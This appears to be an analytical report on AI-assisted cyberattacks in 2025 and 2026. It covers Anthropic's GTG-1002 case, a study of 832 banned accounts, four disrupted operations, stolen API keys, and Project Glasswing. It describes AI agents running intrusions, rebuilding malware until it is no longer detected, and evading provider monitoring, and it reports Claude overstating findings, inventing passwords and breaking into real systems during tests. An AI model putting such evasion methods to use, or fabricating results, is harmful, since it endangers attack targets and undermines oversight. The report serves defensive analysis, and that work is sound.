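The rate of requests in the attack shows that the group had automated its work, but not how much of the judgement came from Claude. Anthropic's report treats the rate as proof that a model was working autonomously. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its post, which had wrongly given the peak as thousands of requests per second. There were thousands of requests in total, often several per second. No person could type that fast, but a simple script could send requests at that rate.

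### Whether it mattered

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* argues that a few successes among dozens of attempts undercut Anthropic's claim to have found a dangerous new capability. This is a fair point about Claude's reliability, but a weaker one about harm. A failed attempt takes a spy very little effort when a model carries out most of the attack, and a few successes can be very valuable if one of them is against a government agency.

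Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but was alarmed that the AI largely ran the sequence by itself. He compared the campaign to the "hello world" program that beginners write to show that a programming language works. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* also described the campaign as the start of a new era for AI agents in cyberattacks, though it acknowledged that people had supervised this attack.

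Anthropic also said that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The case is weak evidence for that, since GTG-1002 was skilled and had to build its framework first. But others can copy such software or build their own. Guru and colleagues found more low- and mid-skilled users turning to Claude for live intrusions in the months that followed.

The most concrete limit on the campaign was Claude's unreliability. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down. Critics cite these errors as a reason to doubt how autonomous the campaign was, and Anthropic called them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors also gave the targets some accidental protection, which better models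 are likely to remove.

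## What 832 banned accounts were used for

GTG-1002 was an unusually ambitious user of Claude. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to see what attackers more commonly want from the model. Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, especially writing malware. Only a few used Claude to move through a network they had already breached. Neither a user's skill nor the number of attack techniques predicted well how dangerous Anthropic judged the account to be.

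### How Anthropic classified the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its investigators' work. It banned others that year, but Guru and colleagues kept only the 832 they knew enough about to classify. They summarised what each user had done and matched the attack techniques in each summary to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's goals. That is about 17 observations per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so the researchers apparently counted each technique once per account. If so, a user who asked for help with malware once counts the same as one who asked a thousand times. The observations also don't show whether any attack succeeded.

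### Why the risk score adds its parts

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the harm that resulted or could have resulted. Guru and colleagues add these three factors because they wanted to find the cases that most deserve attention, including cases where one factor is absent or unclear. Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing.

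This table gives each factor an invented score out of ten. The first two cases follow scenarios that Guru and colleagues describe.

| Case (invented scores) | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal builds working malware but has no known victim | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| A beginner creates a self-spreading attack program by accident | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
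| A petty fraudster polishes a few scam emails | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| A known spy group translates some documents | 9 | 1 | 7 | 63 | 17 |

Multiplying the component scores gives the malware developer a total of zero, lower than the petty fraudster's. An analyst working down the list might then never reach the developer's case, even though the developer could find a victim the following week. Adding the scores instead keeps the case near the top of the list.

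Because the score is a sum, the spy group in the last row scores as high as the malware developer, even though the model did almost nothing for it. A high score can reflect how dangerous a user already was, so the score does not measure uplift. Guru and colleagues also warn that their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

### What the users wanted

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) sought help building attack capabilities, and 560 of those were developing malware. About 65% wanted to disguise files or code, and 55% wanted to weaken a target's defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a breached network. The rest may have used other tools for this, or may never have reached that stage.

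The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users' requests also shifted towards later stages of an attack. For example, use of AI to identify valid accounts inside a breached network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

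Technical skill and the range of techniques used, which security teams often use to judge attackers, were both weak predictors of risk among these accounts. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score. The correlation for the number of techniques was 0.27. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The gap may be small because the model supplied knowledge that the beginners lacked.

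The stage of the attack was more informative. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This result may be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities that "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring", so using Claude for it directly raises an account's score.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score with only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the group linked its techniques and let Claude act on the results. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack this way, so their count of techniques doesn't include it. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

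### What this means for filtering single requests

A filter that checks one request at a time would have trouble telling the most dangerous users from the rest. Most of the accounts were used to seek malware, so a request for malware reveals little about how dangerous a user is. Lateral movement is a stronger warning sign, but a filter that flagged only that would miss more than nine in ten of these accounts. No single request would show how GTG-1002 had connected its tasks.

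Even a weak filter gets many chances to detect an attacker. If it had a 20% chance of detecting each technique that a user seeks help with, and those chances were independent, it would flag at least one of 16 techniques about 97% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a cover story that works once may work again.

If the provider only blocks the flagged requests, this filter stops about three of the 16 techniques on average and leaves the attacker with the other 13. If a flag instead prompts someone to review the whole account, the provider may be able to stop everything that follows. The findings support using request filters together with account monitoring.

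The study compares only more dangerous attackers with less dangerous ones, so it can't show how well either method would separate attackers from legitimate users. A busy penetration tester's account could show the same signs as a high-risk attacker's. Anthropic now sends riskier dual-use activity through a verification programme so that defenders can continue such work.

### How far the sample can be trusted

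The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Someone who disguised their work well, or used Claude for only a small part of it, is less likely to appear. The 6.5% figure for lateral movement could be too low if such requests often look like ordinary network administration, or too high because long and serious intrusions leave more for investigators to document.

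Guru and colleagues also say the number of attackers using AI is growing. A selected subset of banned accounts can't show this, because its size depends on how many attackers the company catches and how many cases it can document.

Anthropic scored the accounts itself from private records, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Such judgements are difficult even with good evidence, as the security experts showed when they disagreed about which demonstrations of software flaws were risky. As a check, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed (rank correlation 0.96). The results don't depend much on how they rated skill, but their ratings of the model's contribution and the impact could still be wrong.

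The rise from 33% to 56% is the hardest result to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and it could even account for the whole rise. Suppose 1,000 lower-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of the year. In the first half, the provider catches 400 of the lower-risk group and 200 of the higher-risk group, so a third of the banned accounts are higher risk. In the second half, it again catches 400 of the lower-risk group but catches 500 of the higher-risk group, so the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though the attackers haven't changed.

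Better detection could explain the entire rise only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk users, relative to lower-risk ones. That would be a large improvement for a single year, but it is possible, because the company strengthened its classifiers after discovering GTG-1002 in September 2025, around the start of the second half.

Improvements in Claude could also have raised the scores, which include the model's contribution. The same request would score higher if a newer version gave more useful help. That would be a real increase in danger, even if the attackers had become no more ambitious. The shift towards work inside breached networks suggests that their behaviour changed too, but better detection of that work would produce the same pattern. Some real increase in danger seems likely, though the study gives no good way to estimate its size.

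The telecommunications company Verizon also used most of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. According to theCUBE Research, fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved less common techniques with few existing malware examples. CGTN (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main impact "is currently operational", meaning that it automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. This agrees with what Anthropic found in the GTG-1002 case, but it is not independent confirmation. Verizon (2026) notes that its data predate the latest advances in frontier models, and Verizon warned in its report that the assessment might already be obsolete.

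### What Google and OpenAI have found

Google has a wider view of attacks than a company that sees only its own users, because it can examine misuse of its Gemini models and also owns Mandiant, a security business that investigates breaches for victims. Google expressed more alarm in its reports during 2026. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described state-backed hackers who worked more productively with AI but had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities".

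In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed attackers had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker. But attackers still used AI mostly for research and troubleshooting, much as ordinary users do. By September, the group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, assumed that every attacker used AI in some way and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

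The November report went further. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that turned newly released security patches into attacks and launched them. Someone still had to build and start the system, but Otto writes that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. Google, in the statement he quotes, says only that attackers had fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

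Google does not think the attacks themselves have changed much. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that intruders still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but they can now exploit these weaknesses faster and against more targets. For now, their tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

Many of these tools are free programs written for penetration testers. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used one of them against organisations in sectors including finance, government, healthcare and energy. Later attackers can download the kind of framework that GTG-1002 had to build itself. The software built around a model may therefore soon reveal little about an attacker's skill, although Guru and colleagues had predicted in June that it would increasingly distinguish the most dangerous attackers.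 It still shows that an attack could move quickly.

Google also counted 22 exploited zero-day flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is consistent with attackers getting substantial help from AI, but the count doesn't show how they found the flaws. Some effort also seems wasted. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

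OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found a more modest change, with attackers adding AI to their existing ways of working rather than building new ones around it. The cases included Russian-speaking groups that tried to improve parts of their malware, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025).

OpenAI's later reports cover break-ins less. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February, mainly covers scams and covert influence campaigns. The October 2026 report covers Russian and Iranian propaganda, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Much of the apparent disagreement with Google may therefore come from timing. OpenAI's October 2025 findings on hacking closely resemble Google's from February 2026, and both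 came before the models that solved the Zero Energy range.

All three companies have found attackers using AI mainly to carry out familiar methods more efficiently. Google's November report focuses on automated exploitation, while Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that the greater risk is the speed and breadth AI adds across a whole attack.

Google and OpenAI also agree that attackers don't stick to one model, which makes monitoring harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. The automated system in Google's November report was connected to several companies' models and to others running on local machines, so no provider could see all of its requests. Google's evidence came from a server that the operator had left exposed, with data stolen from victims still on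 it.

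## Attacks disrupted in 2026 and the use of stolen API keys

In September 2026, Anthropic described cyber operations that it had found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the attackers used Claude through API keys they had stolen from Anthropic's customers. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a provider's model, and the provider bills the key's owner for that use.

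Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical misuse. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Anthropic did publish technical traces that other organisations can search for, which critics had said were missing from its account of GTG-1002.

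### Four operations

The first case involves a suspected Russian espionage group whose activity matches that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

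People chose each target, but the group used AI at every stage, from research to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware, and if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders normally gain time by learning to recognise a hacking tool, because the attacker then has to make a new one. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace their tools faster than defenders can respond.

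Microsoft had already described the group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi users in July, and Martin reports that Microsoft linked them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. This outside support makes the attribution more credible, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

The second case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data from companies and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into software suppliers to reach those suppliers' customers, and one breach gave them data from about 200 organisations. AI agents did nearly all the work in that operation, which also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about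 34 hours.

These attackers often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details of systems they did not understand. One attacker claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 by reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a record of paid security work is weak evidence of good intentions.

The third, Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for unknown software flaws. Its AI agents worked around the clock, even while the operators were away, studying products, writing attacks and testing them on the group's own copies. They found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Separate work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month, though Anthropic doesn't say how many were real. The group also targeted about 50 organisations and stole student records from an education company and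 citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to two Chinese undergraduates. Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, and one of those had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. The case is therefore little evidence of what untrained people can do with Claude. It is also unclear whom the group was working for. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and the group did collect foreign military and government material, but its operators focused their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China.

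The fourth attacker was a lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. They used Claude to help develop an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. They also used AI to build a search engine for exposing people linked to a political movement, and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of personal data, including health identifiers.

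This is probably the report's best evidence of uplift, since one person carried out a campaign that would normally need a team. But Anthropic doesn't say how skilled the hacktivist already was, and nobody can know how far they would have got without Claude.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Total running time | Other times reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian group | More than 20 | Not given | Several days spent analysing the drone's vision system |
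| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No total given | Not given | About three weeks on one stolen API key |
| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 | Not given | More than a dozen possible flaws in one month |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42, with access inside at least 14 | A month, all on stolen keys | None |

These times don't suggest that Anthropic had become faster at stopping attackers. GTG-1002 had some access to Claude for up to 24 days after its first confirmed attack, about as long as the stolen key was in use. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed either of the 2026 cases, or whether Anthropic, the key's owner or the attackers ended the use of the stolen key.

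Three weeks is a long time at the speed these attackers worked. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

### How attackers get the keys

Many customers expose their keys by accident, for example by leaving them in public code or inside a mobile app. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords. Other attackers find keys after breaking into a company's network, or infect people's computers with malware that collects keys. Anthropic says the keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that the attackers did not breach Anthropic's own systems.

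In August 2026, criminals released data from 5,871 infected computers for free to attract buyers. Okta, a company that sells login security, examined the data and found 24 working API keys for AI services. It also found login tokens for Anthropic accounts from 404 of the computers, or about 7%. A login token shows that someone has already signed in, so a thief who copies one may not need a password or a second login check. About 29% of the Anthropic tokens had not yet expired.

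An attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. Okta mentions one organisation whose bill for stolen AI use came to nearly $1 million. Using a stolen key also hides the attacker's identity, because the provider's records show the activity under the owner's name.

### Why stolen keys weaken both kinds of control

Someone who steals an API key benefits from any checks the owner passed at sign-up, including those on identity, location and payment. If the owner has verified access, the thief may also get the looser safeguards that come with it, which is a good reason to set security conditions for verified users.

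Some design controls, such as trained refusal and classifiers, can still block a plainly malicious request sent with a stolen key, because they respond to what the request contains. A stolen key is most useful to an attacker whose requests are dual-use, because for those requests the provider depends more on knowing who is asking.

The attacker's requests are also mixed with the owner's, which makes monitoring harder. An attack that used about 73 million tokens, the median length of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, might look suspicious on an account opened the same day, but it would add less than 1% to the usage of a company that normally uses 10 billion tokens a month. The hacktivist made the activity even harder to see by spreading it across several stolen keys, because account reviews work less well when an attack is split among different customers' accounts.

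The owner's data-retention terms can help the thief as well, since a zero-retention contract may leave investigators with nothing to look back at.

Even when the provider detects the attack, banning the account cuts off a legitimate customer whose products may depend on the model, while the attacker can switch to another stolen key. Cancelling only the stolen key does less damage, though the owner's software may still stop working until someone replaces the key. The provider also has to be more certain before it acts, and the delay gives the attacker more time.

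Identity checks have a similar weakness. Anthropic can ask users to prove who they are when it suspects them of reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. A real customer whose key has been stolen would pass, and the thief could keep using the key until someone cancelled it.

A key's owner may be better able than the provider to spot the theft, because it knows what its own software normally does. That is a good reason to send alerts to the customer, as in Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Okta also recommends spending caps, limits on which network addresses can use a key, and login credentials that expire quickly. These measures would make a stolen key less valuable, though they would not stop every theft.

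### The resale of model access

Many stolen keys pass through brokers to fraudulent resellers, who use each key until it runs out and then replace it. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that hijacked access to AI systems and sold it through a commercial marketplace. The researchers' decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI infrastructure between December 2025 and January 2026. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were also using intermediaries and automated sign-ups to get anonymous access to premium models.

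Some users of unofficial resellers are academic researchers rather than criminals. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Most of the researchers worked in places such as China, where AI companies restrict access. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services. A provider that finds a reseller's account may therefore be seeing requests from both researchers and attackers, with no direct way of knowing who sent which.

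Customers can't be sure what they are buying either. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether they supplied the advertised model. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude but secretly supplied a different model. The group also stole its customers' Anthropic logins and sold them to other resellers.

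Resale networks can also survive large bans. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude a day through more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such a network so that it can act against all the accounts at once.

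### Failed attempts to reach an unreleased model

Another group used stolen keys while trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. This Russian-speaking criminal group had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. It then broke into an AI vendor's system for testing models and took the vendor's API keys for several providers. From then on, it used those keys to keep attacking the vendor and other targets.

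The group next attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, and Anthropic says all of them failed. An ordinary customer's key does not necessarily give access to a model that the provider has shared with only a few organisations, so limiting access can still protect such a model when keys leak.

Unauthorised people have sometimes gained access to models with a limited release. In April, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release. According to the report, one member's job with an Anthropic contractor had helped the group gain access, and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

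### Why Anthropic found no attacks using Fable or Mythos

All the cyber operations in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic writes that "no malicious activity was found on Claude Fable or Mythos", its most capable models, and points to their safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason, but there are several other possible explanations.

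One explanation is that attackers had little time to use Fable. Anthropic launched it on June 9, so it was available for at most 12 weeks of the nine-month period. Attacks that began in August may also have gone unnoticed until after the report, since the hacktivist's campaign lasted a month.

The significance of finding nothing also depends on which cases Anthropic counted. The report's introduction says only that none of its misuse cases involved these models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. If the statement about cyber misuse likewise covers only the selected cases, it is weak evidence. The report describes five main hacking operations. If they had been spread evenly over nine months, about 1.5 would have fallen within Fable's 12 weeks. Even if one attacker in three would have chosen a Fable without special safeguards, there would still have been about a 60% chance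 that the report contained no Fable case.

The statement is much stronger evidence if it covers every account that Anthropic investigated for cyber misuse. The company's earlier study documented 832 banned accounts in a year, or about 190 in 12 weeks. If even one in ten of those users would have chosen an unprotected Fable, Anthropic should have found about 19 cases, and would be unlikely to find none by chance.

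Fable's safeguards could also affect the count. They pass risky requests to a weaker model, so an attack attempted on Fable might appear in the records as misuse of the weaker model. The absence of cases involving Mythos is less surprising because the public has no access to it.

The best evidence that the safeguards deterred anyone comes from Zhipu, a Chinese AI company. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities into its own model but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The safeguards may deter attackers less, because an attacker may need only a few good answers, while Zhipu needed many to train its model.

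Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, as WDBO noted, so it had reasons to present its best models as safe. But publishing cases of misuse brings a company bad publicity. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone gives them an incentive or requires them to, Martin reports.

### What evidence would settle the question

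Anthropic could publish how many malicious users tried Fable, how many requests its safeguards blocked, and what those users did next. If many were blocked and then moved to other models, that would suggest prevention was working. The absence of successful attacks would be weak evidence that the safeguards worked if hardly any malicious users had tried Fable. Anthropic could also help by publishing misuse rates for Fable and Opus over the same weeks, adjusted for how much people used each model.

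The company would also need to know how much misuse its monitoring misses. It could ask testers to run disguised attacks on simulated targets through ordinary accounts, without warning the investigators. Suppose five real attacks had happened on Fable. If monitoring caught half of all attacks, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time. If it caught one in ten, it would miss all five about 59% of the time, so finding no attacks would be weak evidence that none had happened.

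A search for attacks can miss incidents, as happened when Anthropic investigated its own security tests. In July, after scanning about 141,000 test records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan had overlooked a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident in them. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Customers who disguise their attacks could be harder to find. Anthropic also found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the first three incidents, which is some evidence that classifiers can prevent such attacks.

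Evidence from victims' networks can reveal attacks that a provider has missed. The security company Sophos identified a Claude Opus 4.5 agent among a criminal group's tools, according to *Hackers Used Claude To Engineer 70 Antivirus Evasion Tactics, Sophos Finds*. Finding Fable in an attack that Anthropic had not detected would be clear evidence of missed misuse, but investigators can't always identify the model. Google Threat Intelligence Group could say only that the model behind the zero-day exploit it reported in May was probably not Google's Gemini.

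An outside investigator with access to the provider's records could check the blocked attempts and the monitoring. Anthropic has agreed to let the evaluation organisation METR investigate the four test incidents with wide access to records and staff. A similar review of customer misuse would have to start quickly, because Anthropic's retention period for business customers was only 30 days.

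## Claude Mythos Preview: keeping a model from the public

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar tool. They found a very large number of flaws, but repairs were much slower. By November, the maintainers of open-source software (free code that anyone can use), who are often volunteers, had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

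### The evidence behind the decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the announcement, attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber abilities. With little human guidance, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and often write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

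Standard tests had become too easy to show how much the model had improved. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges from the capture-the-flag set Cybench on each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce a known flaw in real software from a rough description, it succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, the previous best Claude model.

The gap was much wider when the models had to write exploits. Anthropic gave them crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to the Anthropic figure that software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The system card describes a test of 250 attempts,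 which would make Mythos Preview's success rate 72%.

That figure overstates the model's versatility. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version of Firefox. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a malicious page can do. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed the two flaws, and across both tests it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. In a separate test by outside experts, it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

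The flaws Mythos Preview found in real software are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in a widely used video program, where automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

### Who got access, and on what terms

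Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

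Tech Brew reports that partners initially asked for confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened so that partners could share what they learned with other companies and the public.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company looked for organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

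Once admitted, partners could work without interruption from filters. Anthropic used classifiers only to watch for three kinds of use:

- prohibited use, such as building a self-spreading computer worm, which almost never has an innocent purpose;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits;
- ordinary dual use, such as searching for flaws.

The classifiers did not block anything. A team repairing a browser may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, so blocking exploits would have stopped some of the work the project was meant to support. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind of use and much of the second.

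This made the choice of partners the main safeguard in the design. But vetting an organisation does not control everyone connected with it. If an unauthorised group did use Mythos Preview, as reported, monitoring also failed to end the group's access before journalists learned of it.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first progress update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

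By October, Anthropic had raised the partners' total to at least 129,000 verified flaws, found between April and July. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the data came from a survey of only some partners and that it expected the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these figures, which count flaws found rather than flaws repaired.

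Repairs are easier to track in open-source software, where Anthropic ran its own search. After the model flags a possible flaw, Anthropic or an outside security firm usually reproduces it and reports it to the maintainers, who have to write the patch. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 possible flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but agreed with the severity rating for only 62%.

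Maintainers also rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Totals based on Claude's ratings may therefore considerably overstate the number of serious flaws.

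Anthropic publishes a running count of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

| Open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
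| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers fixed about 100 a month over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a flaw as patched once the fix is in the project's code, but users are protected only after they install it.

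The main shortage is people's time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, helped them patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The harshest assessment comes from VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, which sells information about software flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". That count comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual flaws. Anthropic publishes details there only after the time allowed for a repair has run out, so the ledger probably lags behind the dashboard. This delay may not explain the whole difference between the counts, and Garrity found other inconsistencies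 in the records. Even by the higher count of 629 fixes, most of the reported flaws remained open.

VulnCheck also argues that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 it had traced to the company. This is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws are, because the number would also be low if Glasswing worked as intended and maintainers fixed most flaws before anyone exploited them.

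### Whether withholding the model was justified

The main argument for withholding the model was that defenders needed time. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Willison, who was not a partner, thought the risks were credible and the delay was "a reasonable trade-off". He pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and the data-transfer tool curl, who were already receiving large numbers of good AI-written reports.

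Defenders gained perhaps one to seven months, depending on which rival model one counts and how well the rivals' safeguards worked. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on the UK AI Security Institute's Last Ones range. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, and it released a filtered public version of its own, Claude Fable 5. The institute estimates that downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which would make an equivalent available to anyone between August and November.

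Large companies with their own engineers could do a lot in that time, as Mozilla did, but volunteer maintainers could not. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Slow repairs reduced the benefit of the head start, but they also strengthen the case against an open release in April, when attackers would have had the same tool and even fewer flaws would have been fixed.

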